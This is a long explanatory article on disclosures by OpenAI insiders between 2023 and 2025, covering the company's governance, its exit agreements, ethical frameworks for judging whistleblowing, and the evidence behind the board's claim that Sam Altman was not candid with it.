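# Disclosures by AI lab insiders, 2023 to 2025, and what came of them

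## Who were the insiders, and what had OpenAI promised?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Between November 2023 and December 2025, some people who worked there or sat on its board told outsiders what they thought had gone wrong inside the company. Directors claimed that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been honest with them. Researchers and other staff complained of weak security, rushed safety tests and exit agreements that kept former colleagues quiet. A few people at other AI developers also spoke out. OpenAI disputes much of this.

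An *insider disclosure* is information about a company that a current or former employee or director shares with someone the company did not choose to tell. A *leak* is a disclosure of confidential material without permission, whether or not the person was right to share it. A researcher who writes on social media that she resigned because her team lacked resources has made a disclosure, but probably not a leak. If she gives a reporter the company's contracts, that disclosure is also a leak.

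### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they could expect from donors, so they set up a profit-making company under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a ceiling, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times the investment.

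Three scholars of nonprofit law, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), described how the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC. As general partner, that company had the power to run the partnership in which staff and outside investors held their interests. It also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft was a minority owner. A majority of the nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole business, regardless of how much of the money had come from elsewhere.

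As directors of a nonprofit, OpenAI's board members also owed their duties to the charity's purpose. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the board and can sue it. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, points out that usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. OpenAI described its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

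OpenAI warned investors in its operating agreement that it might never make a profit, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Employees and investors signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their financial stake. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023 but had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023), citing Axios, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did. This was a startling way to treat a partner, but it was within the board's rights, since the directors could dismiss the chief executive by their own vote without any investor's consent.

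Six people held that power, as Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* lists them. Three worked for the company:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three were independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
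- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Until the dismissal, the board had three employees and three outsiders, so the outsiders could not remove Altman without the vote of at least one director who worked for him. Sutskever supplied that vote. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that a majority of the board was independent, which was true of the four directors who remained that evening but not of the six who had sat until then. The outsiders had lost the majority they held in March 2019, when OpenAI listed a board of five outsiders and the same three employees.

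OpenAI has since changed this structure, and some of the later disclosures are about that change. OpenAI announced the new arrangement on October 28, 2025, and its *Our structure* describes it. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of others as well as those of its owners. Returns are no longer capped. The Foundation still appoints the business's directors and can replace them. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the rest.

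### Pay that staff could not spend

OpenAI's 2019 structure protected the board from shareholders but did much less to protect it from the people OpenAI paid in equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies this as the flaw, because employees and large suppliers with a stake in future profits could push the company toward profit as hard as any shareholder. Aprill and colleagues make a similar point about the letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned. They write that the letter might have meant more if the signers had not stood to gain from a company then reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

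The equity consisted of *profit participation units*, which Victor and Woo describe in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. Employees earned the units over time. Units already earned were *vested*, which ordinarily means that they belonged to the employee. But the profits may never come, and to get money from the units before then, the holder has to sell them to someone willing to wait.

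OpenAI controlled sales of its equity. Its shares were not listed on a stock exchange, and private sales needed its permission. OpenAI (2025) restated in a public notice that any transfer of its equity without the company's written consent is void. Most staff could therefore sell only through a *tender offer*, an organised sale in which the company finds an investor and lets employees sell to it on set terms.

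The December 2024 equity sale shows how much a company could decide. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported the terms from a source with knowledge of them. SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of equity at $210 a share, and about 400 current and former employees could take part if they had received their equity more than two years earlier. They had until December 24 to choose, and each could sell at most $10 million. The eligible holdings came to about $2 billion, so up to $400 million might go unsold. OpenAI had decided in advance that former employees would bear the shortfall. Current employees could sell their full allowance, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each.

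Those terms were an improvement. According to Goldman, earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who went to competitors. In June 2024, after criticism, OpenAI told staff that it had changed its policies so that both groups could participate equally, though this seems to have applied only until the buyer's money ran out. Someone thinking of criticising the company after leaving risked losing the units outright, or keeping them but never being invited to sell, which would be much the same for someone who needed the money.

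### Two kinds of silence

People often use "NDA" for any contract that keeps a former employee quiet. The term then covers two different promises, and several of the cases depend on the difference between them.

A *nondisclosure agreement* is a promise to keep confidential information secret. It would forbid a former researcher to say, "The model we finished training last month scored twice as high on the biology tests as the one on sale," because the result is secret, even though the statement doesn't criticize the company and might flatter it. Most technology companies ask for such a promise, and AI developers have better reasons than most, since some of what their staff know would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

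A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are public. A former employee who has signed one cannot say, for example, that "OpenAI cares more about launching products than about safety", although the statement reveals no secrets and anyone who never worked there can say it.

The second promise does more damage to public understanding because it lets former staff praise the company but not criticize it. Outsiders hear a skewed sample and may mistake the absence of complaints for contentment. The effect is worse if former staff may not mention the promise itself. According to Kelsey Piper's May 2024 report for Vox, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI's exit papers contained both kinds of promise, bound the signer for life, and prohibited even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

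### The promises

Insiders could hold OpenAI to its public statements, so they seldom had to argue from their own views about how dangerous AI might be. Apart from the company's structure, three promises come up repeatedly.

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have both their own staff and outside experts test models before release, and to protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model (anyone who copies them has the model).

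The same month, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a share of the company's computing power.

The Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. This is OpenAI's own set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks before release.

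The Framework appeared a month after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, so his conduct before then cannot be judged against it. All three promises were voluntary, and breaking them was not in itself illegal. They were also loosely worded in places. A commitment to test a model before release does not specify how many days testers should get, so a company and its employees could disagree in good faith about whether the company had kept it.

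### Who spoke, and to whom

The four cases with the fullest public record all concern OpenAI. They are the board's statement about Altman; the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak; the refusal of Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, to sign a non-disparagement agreement; and employees' accounts of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. This is no evidence that other companies behaved better. OpenAI was the most famous developer, it had made unusually lofty promises, and reporters were watching it closely after November 2023. A company whose departing employees all signed non-disparagement agreements and kept quiet would produce no cases, and its employees would seem content to outsiders.

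The best known joint statement, the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reached beyond OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, count 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among its signers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. Much of what insiders said in these two years was similarly an informed judgment about priorities, with few documents attached. The exit papers are the main exception. Gizmodo described a second Vox report based on hundreds of leaked documents, including some signed by senior executives.

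Insiders also supplied material for other people's work. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, covered a compilation by two watchdog groups, much of which the press had already published. She also repeated the journalist Karen Hao's account of his own executives' doubts about Altman in 2023. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes how other insiders, who had left the company, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped fund early on. They urged the judge to take the company's nonprofit origins seriously.

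| Date | Who spoke | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | OpenAI's board | The public | Altman's alleged lack of candor with the directors |
| May 17, 2024 | Jan Leike, on resigning | The public, on X | Safety losing out to "shiny products" |
| May 17 and 22, 2024 | Former employees, Kokotajlo among them | Vox | Exit terms that put vested equity at risk |
| Late May 2024 | Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | *The Economist*; Toner also on a podcast | Their reasons for dismissing Altman |
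| June 4, 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | His firing and OpenAI's security |
| June 4, 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The public, in an open letter | Confidentiality terms that block warnings about risk |
| July 2024 | Unnamed OpenAI employees | *The Washington Post* | Pressure to finish GPT-4o's safety tests quickly |
| July 2024 | Unnamed whistleblowers | The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator | Agreements that they said unlawfully discouraged reports to regulators |
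| August 2024 | Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former Superalignment researcher | California's governor and legislative leaders | OpenAI's opposition to a state AI safety bill |
| September 17, 2024 | Saunders and Toner | A US Senate subcommittee | Safety and security at AI companies |
| October 23, 2024 | Suchir Balaji, former researcher | *The New York Times* | Use of copyrighted work in training |
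| January 2025 | Steven Adler, former safety researcher | The public, on X | The pace of the race to AGI |
| April 2025 | 12 former employees | A federal court in California | OpenAI's plan to loosen nonprofit control |
| May 2025 | People at OpenAI in 2023 | Karen Hao, in *The Atlantic*, and a book | Executives' doubts about Altman |
| June 2025 | Two watchdog groups, using insiders' accounts | The public | Governance and leadership, in "The OpenAI Files" |
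| October 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, under oath | Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit | The case he had made against Altman in 2023 |
| October 28, 2025 | Steven Adler | Readers of *The New York Times* | OpenAI's claims about mental health and erotic content |
| December 2025 | Unnamed people close to OpenAI's economic research | *Wired* | Alleged reluctance to publish unwelcome findings about AI and jobs |

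## What would make a disclosure justified?

An employee who takes a company's secrets to a reporter usually breaks a promise, so the act needs a defence even if the company has behaved badly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) describes a common view that *whistleblowing* (insider disclosure meant to expose or stop wrongdoing) is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Philosophers and judges disagree about what can outweigh it.

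### Preventing harm

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed what The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* calls the standard framework in the field. He had in mind engineers who know that a product is dangerous. As quoted by Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he holds that they may go public if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm
- they have told their superiors
- their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, and they then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors

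De George adds two conditions before insiders *must* go public. They need documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

An engineer with a grave worry and no documents may therefore speak once she has taken it all the way up the company, but she has no duty to. That seems too lenient where outsiders cannot check what she says. The conditions also fit AI companies awkwardly, because they concern harm that a product *will* do. A researcher who thinks a safety test was rushed usually cannot say that the model will hurt anyone, only that the company is now less likely to notice if the model is dangerous. The sensible adjustment is to weigh the size of the possible harm together with its likelihood. The Ethics Centre's version of the conditions also covers harm from a company's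 policies and harm to employees, so an exit agreement could qualify.

### Avoiding complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's approach conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers. He tests his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. Boisjoly's testimony could not save the crew, who were already dead, but most people think he was right to give it.

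Davis holds that an employee should speak because staying silent would make her a party to a wrong, even if she doesn't expect speaking to prevent anything. CIO Wiki quotes his condition from a 2003 text: an employee must speak if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work "will contribute … to the wrong if … she does not publicly reveal what she knows".

Defenders of the standard view reply that its conditions were only meant to be sufficient, so a justified disclosure that fails them is not a counterexample. They add that a false official record of a disaster is itself a harm, and that testimony can prevent it.

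Davis's view explains why a safety researcher may feel bound to speak when a colleague in sales does not. But according to CIO Wiki, it applies only to people who still work for the firm, so it would not cover several of the best-known OpenAI critics, who spoke after they had left.

### What the judges in Strasbourg ask

The rulings of the European Court of Human Rights are useful for judging when a disclosure is justified, because its judges have had to decide real cases in which both sides had reasonable arguments. The court hears complaints against European states, so its rulings do not bind a company in San Francisco.

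Iacob Guja was head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors, including a note in which the deputy speaker of parliament asked the Prosecutor General to get personally involved in a case against four police officers. His employer dismissed him. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled unanimously that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression (press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Guja v. Moldova*, 2008). Guja had no good way to raise the matter internally, because the office had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing and the Prosecutor General had known of the note for about six months without showing any sign of acting on it.

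The court weighed six things:

- whether the person had another effective channel
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the damage to the employer
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

The European Court of Human Rights refined its criteria for protecting whistleblowers in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and had given a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. Luxembourg's courts convicted and fined him. The European court ruled in his favor, but only by twelve votes to five (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*).

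Several of the refinements matter for AI companies. Employees should normally complain internally first, but they may go straight outside if the internal channel is unreliable, retaliation is likely, or the problem concerns the essence of what the employer does. The information can concern lawful conduct if that conduct is reprehensible or a matter of real public controversy. The public interest is strongest for illegal conduct and weakest for merely controversial conduct. The judges now count all the harm a disclosure does, to clients and the public as well as to the employer.

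De George permits a disclosure only if it meets every one of his conditions. The court's registry explains in its guide, *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, updated in February 2026, that the judges weigh all six criteria together and rank none above the others. Under the court's approach, strong documentary evidence can make up for not taking the complaint to the board.

### Five questions

Five questions cover most of what De George and the Strasbourg court look for. As in the court's approach, a good answer to one can make up for a poor answer to another.

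1. *How serious was the matter?* Harm, wrongdoing and public interest all count here, and lawbreaking counts most. Much of what OpenAI's insiders alleged could be blameworthy without being illegal.
2. *How good was the evidence?* This depends on what the person saw, what they could document and how carefully they checked. Motive is relevant too. A grudge does not make a contract false, but it is a reason to discount an unsupported recollection.
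3. *Were inside channels tried?* De George wants employees to exhaust them all. The court's exceptions are more realistic for people whose employer controls whether they can ever sell their equity.
4. *Was more revealed than necessary?* De George's conditions contain nothing on this, and for AI it may be the most important omission. If an employee publishes an exit agreement, the main cost is the company's embarrassment. If she publishes model weights, strangers may pay for it.
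5. *Could disclosure be expected to help?* De George demands strong evidence of this before he will call disclosure a duty. For permission, a reasonable prospect seems enough, and helping can include giving regulators or job applicants a truer picture.

The list omits complicity because complicity mainly affects whether a person *must* speak, and the harder dispute in these cases is usually whether they were entitled to. It omits the severity of the punishment because that is a fact about the employer's conduct.

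### Justified, borne out, effective

A disclosure is *justified at the time* if it was reasonable given the evidence and options the person had when they acted. It is *borne out* if later evidence supports the claim. Suppose an employee reads a test log, finds no biological-weapons tests, asks her manager about it, gets no answer and tells a regulator. Months later, she learns that another team had run the tests and filed them elsewhere. Her disclosure was justified at the time but not borne out. If a colleague repeats a lunchroom rumour that later evidence supports, that disclosure is borne out but was not justified at the time.

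The European Court of Human Rights makes much the same distinction. In *Halet*, it said that a whistleblower who diligently checked the information cannot lose protection merely because it later proves inaccurate. It also recalled an earlier case in which it had refused to find good faith because the applicant relied on a rumour and had no evidence.

Whether a disclosure changed anything is a separate question, and it depends on what would have happened without it. For example, a company might drop a contract term three weeks after a newspaper prints it, but if its lawyers had already drafted a replacement, the story brought the change forward by only a month or two. The best evidence is what the company was planning beforehand, what reasons it gave for the change, and whether rivals that had no leak made the same change.

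Halet won his case even though his disclosure may have changed little. Luxembourg's government pointed out that he had disclosed 16 documents, while an earlier source had already disclosed some 45,000 pages about the same firm's work. The results of a disclosure therefore don't show whether it was justified, since even a reckless one can lead to a good reform.

### The risk of acting alone

When several people know a secret, any one of them can reveal it, whatever the others think. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many disclosures even if everyone means well.

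Suppose five employees know the same worrying thing, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they should disclose it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes public is about 41%. For *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes public is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With twenty people and the same 10%, it reaches 88%.

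Although none of the five is reckless or biased, the person with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits decides for everyone, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published.

Agreement among colleagues makes a mistaken disclosure much less likely. If the five go public only when at least three favour it, the chance falls from 41% to under 1%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend pooling evidence and taking a majority vote where possible. Someone who cannot safely consult anybody can still ask what it would mean if everyone else who knows the secret had decided to keep it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a member of a group of four should act only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by a full standard deviation of the estimation error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not afflict every agent as such.

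These figures assume that people judge independently, but colleagues who read the same messages and trust the same managers do not. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would drop back to 10%, but five signatures would provide no more evidence than one.

Someone who goes public has to be right about both the facts and the effects of publishing. Documents such as a signed contract help with the facts, because outsiders can check them instead of relying on one employee's reading of events. They do not show that publishing was wise, and some documents are dangerous to publish because the information in them is genuine.

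The obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues accept that most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a fair vote might include people beyond the few with access. They also concede that their principle could make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity.

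That concession matters at OpenAI, where staff who feared for their vested equity already had a strong reason to keep quiet. The chance that one of five would speak was therefore probably well below the simple model's estimate. The curse is a good reason to check the evidence and consult a colleague, but it does little to justify presuming that silence is right.

### Four different acts

People often call all four OpenAI cases whistleblowing, but they involve quite different acts.

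| Case | What people did | Kind of act | Main safeguard against one person's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board and Altman | Four directors voted to dismiss him, and OpenAI announced that he had not been consistently candid | An official decision with a public accusation; not a leak | A majority vote |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | He sent a memo to the board and a draft to outsiders | The memo used an inside channel; the draft was a disclosure, and OpenAI called it a leak | For the memo, the board's own judgment; for the draft, mainly his own care |
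| Daniel Kokotajlo | He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement; contracts later reached the press | The refusal disclosed nothing; the contracts were a leak | Documents that others could read |
| GPT-4o's safety testing | Unnamed employees spoke to a newspaper | A disclosure, and a leak if the details were confidential | Several sources and the newspaper's checks |

The directors had no higher body to complain to, so the question about inside channels is whether they could have dealt with Altman another way. Their vote protected OpenAI against one director's misjudgment, but not against an error all four shared, and the staff had no part in it.

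Aschenbrenner's memo and his draft should be judged separately. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines the term broadly enough to include an unauthorised report to someone inside the organisation, so a memo that bypasses managers might qualify. But the memo kept the information within the company, a step De George would require before any public warning. The draft went outside the company, so whether sharing it was justified depends mainly on what it contained and whether that was confidential.

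Kokotajlo's refusal broke no promise and revealed no secret, so it hardly needs the justification that a leak does. The European court does not ask about internal channels when no duty of loyalty or discretion is at issue. But whoever passed on the contracts does have to justify what they revealed.

The employees who described the GPT-4o tests are the hardest to assess. Anonymity protected them from retaliation, but it also means readers can't tell how close they were to the work or whether they had complained internally first. Having several sources strengthens the account only if they did not all get it from the same colleague.

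## What did the OpenAI board accuse Sam Altman of, and does the evidence support it?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive. The board said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was hindering "its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It said it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company, but gave no examples of the alleged lack of candor.

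The board claimed that Altman had misled the directors or kept things from them, that this had hindered their work, and that they had reviewed the matter carefully before firing him. The evidence that has emerged since gives fair support to the claim that he misled them, but very little to the claim of a careful review.

The board's charge that Altman was not candid with it covers more than lying, because a chief executive can also be uncandid by leaving out what his directors need to know. The charge concerns only how he communicated with the board, however. If he lied to one of his executives, that might be a good reason to distrust him, but it would not show that he had misled the board.

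In May 2024, Helen Toner gave the first long account of the directors' reasons on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She accused Altman of years of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors took a long time to act because he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation. She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

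OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the interview. But within days, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, replied in *The Economist* to Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley. They rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is evidence of how Altman treated the new board, but neither man was there to see how he treated the old one.

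Toner, McCauley and others later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. Their testimony makes it possible to test four specific allegations.

### ChatGPT's release

Toner said on the podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter when OpenAI released it in November 2022. She repeated the claim under oath and added that she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

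Toner presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever ran the company.

Taylor and Summers did not deny it in their reply, but said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable defense, because hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so famous, and a chief executive does not usually ask his board's permission for every demonstration.

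The defense works better against a charge of deceit than against a charge of poor communication. OpenAI's directors had an unusual duty to oversee how the company released its technology, and some of them learned of a public release only when the public did. I would call this an omission, and by itself a rather weak reason to dismiss anyone. The directors left Altman in place for almost a year afterwards, which suggests that they did not treat it as decisive.

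### The Startup Fund

On the same podcast, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021 to invest money from Microsoft and other outside investors in young AI companies.

Altman legally owned the fund, as the press reported in February 2024. That spring, OpenAI transferred control of it to Ian Hathaway, one of the fund's partners. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

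If that is right, Altman was not secretly enriching himself. But it doesn't settle what he told the directors, and the public evidence on that is mostly Toner's word. What he told them matters even if he earned nothing, because a board that polices its chief executive's conflicts of interest needs to know if he legally owns a fund.

The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman at the trial over his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not disclose an indirect interest. This adds little to Toner's claim about the fund because it concerns what Altman told senators.

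### The safety reviews

The allegation about safety reviews is the most serious of the four, because the directors could hardly oversee product safety if they had false information about which products had passed a review.

OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal committee that reviewed models before release. McCauley testified that Altman once told the directors the committee had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT. She said it had reviewed only one at the time, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

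Keach Hagey described what seems to be the same episode in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. In her account, the products were three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner asked for proof of the approvals and found only one. The allegation is unusually easy to check, since the committee's records should show how many reviews it had completed on the day Altman spoke.

Altman may have made the false statement by mistake, either because he confused "submitted" with "approved" or because he repeated what a subordinate had told him. McCauley could testify to what Altman said and what the directors found, but not to what he believed. Even so, a careless assurance about a safety review would support a complaint about candor, particularly if he did not try to correct it.

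A second episode involves Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Futurism reported her testimony that Altman incorrectly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Murati is a good witness to the conversation because she was part of it. But she was an executive, not a director, so her account is evidence about Altman's honesty in general rather than his candor with the board.

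### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper that described Anthropic's approach more favorably than that of OpenAI, one of its main competitors. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, so the dispute over the paper added to their existing distrust.

According to Hagey's article, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, but McCauley knew she had said no such thing. In December 2023, a person familiar with Altman's thinking had already told *The New Yorker* that Altman had been clumsy in trying to get a director removed but had not tried to manipulate the board.

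Both sides therefore agree that Altman wanted Toner out, and disagree about whether he lied to get his way.

Sutskever's testimony makes Altman's wish to remove Toner look less sinister. In a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) on October 1, 2025, he recalled that the article had praised Anthropic. He thought it was strange for an OpenAI director to publish it, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave, and at one point he supported asking her. A chief executive can reasonably object when a director publicly compares the company unfavorably with a competitor, but it would still have been unreasonable for Altman to invent a colleague's opinion to win the argument, if he did so.

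### Sutskever's 52-page memo

Sutskever also answered questions about the 52-page memo he had written before the firing for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he believed this at the time and thought the right response was to fire Altman.

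The independent directors asked Sutskever for the memo after he had been discussing his concerns with them. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever collected them and sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to the full board, which included Altman and Brockman. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman.

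Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covered his later testimony at the trial, and readers could easily conclude from the headline that he had been building a file for a year, which is more than he said in the deposition.

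The memo's main weakness is how much of it came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the screenshots from her. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then took him through the memo and asked what he had done to check it.

| What Sutskever wrote | Where he got it | What he checked |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | He did not speak to Lightcap |
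| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about what the lawyer Jason Kwon thought of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | He did not speak to Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Material that included Murati's written review of Altman | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
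| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience | He was a direct witness |

Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving" him.

Relying on Murati weakens some parts of the memo more than others. When she reported what Altman had said to her, she was the best available witness apart from Altman himself. The section about Kwon, for example, appears to describe the same conversation that Murati later described under oath. Hagey reported that Murati had checked with OpenAI's top lawyer at the time and that he had not said what Altman attributed to him. The claim did not depend on rumor, although Sutskever should have asked Kwon too.

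The claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the board, without anyone having to show how Lightcap knew. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, publicly denied the claim in May 2024. He said that Y Combinator had wanted someone else in charge if Altman was going to run OpenAI full time, and that Altman had agreed. Graham may have been describing a messy departure kindly, but a director who was about to vote on Altman's job should have wanted to hear from Graham first.

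Some of the other complaints would be weak even if every fact were right. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, which sounds like indecision. Sutskever also treated the conflicting messages to himself and Pachocki as lying. They may have been lies, but a manager who avoids confrontation can also end up telling people different things.

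In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors. They may have made inquiries he never heard about, but going by his evidence, the board acted before following these leads.

He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He was criticizing his method, but when Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

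### What the witnesses told the jury

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission for money. He wanted $150 billion in damages paid to the nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs. His lawyers therefore had good reason to dwell on Altman's honesty, and the jurors heard a great deal about the events of November 2023.

Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. She said the pattern concerned his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described Sutskever's decision to confide in the directors as a starting point.

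McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and worries they were hearing from senior staff. Piedmont Exedra quoted her as saying that Altman's behavior had caused "repeated crisis events". Smaller interactions over the years had also made her doubt whether she could trust him. Her testimony supports the board's claim that Altman hindered its work, because the directors were responsible for the nonprofit's control of the business but mostly learned what was going on from Altman, whom they were supposed to oversee.

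Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo and made its central accusation. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe development of artificial general intelligence. He had later signed the staff letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, not because he had decided the accusations were false.

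Altman testified the next day, May 12. Molo first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar. When Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

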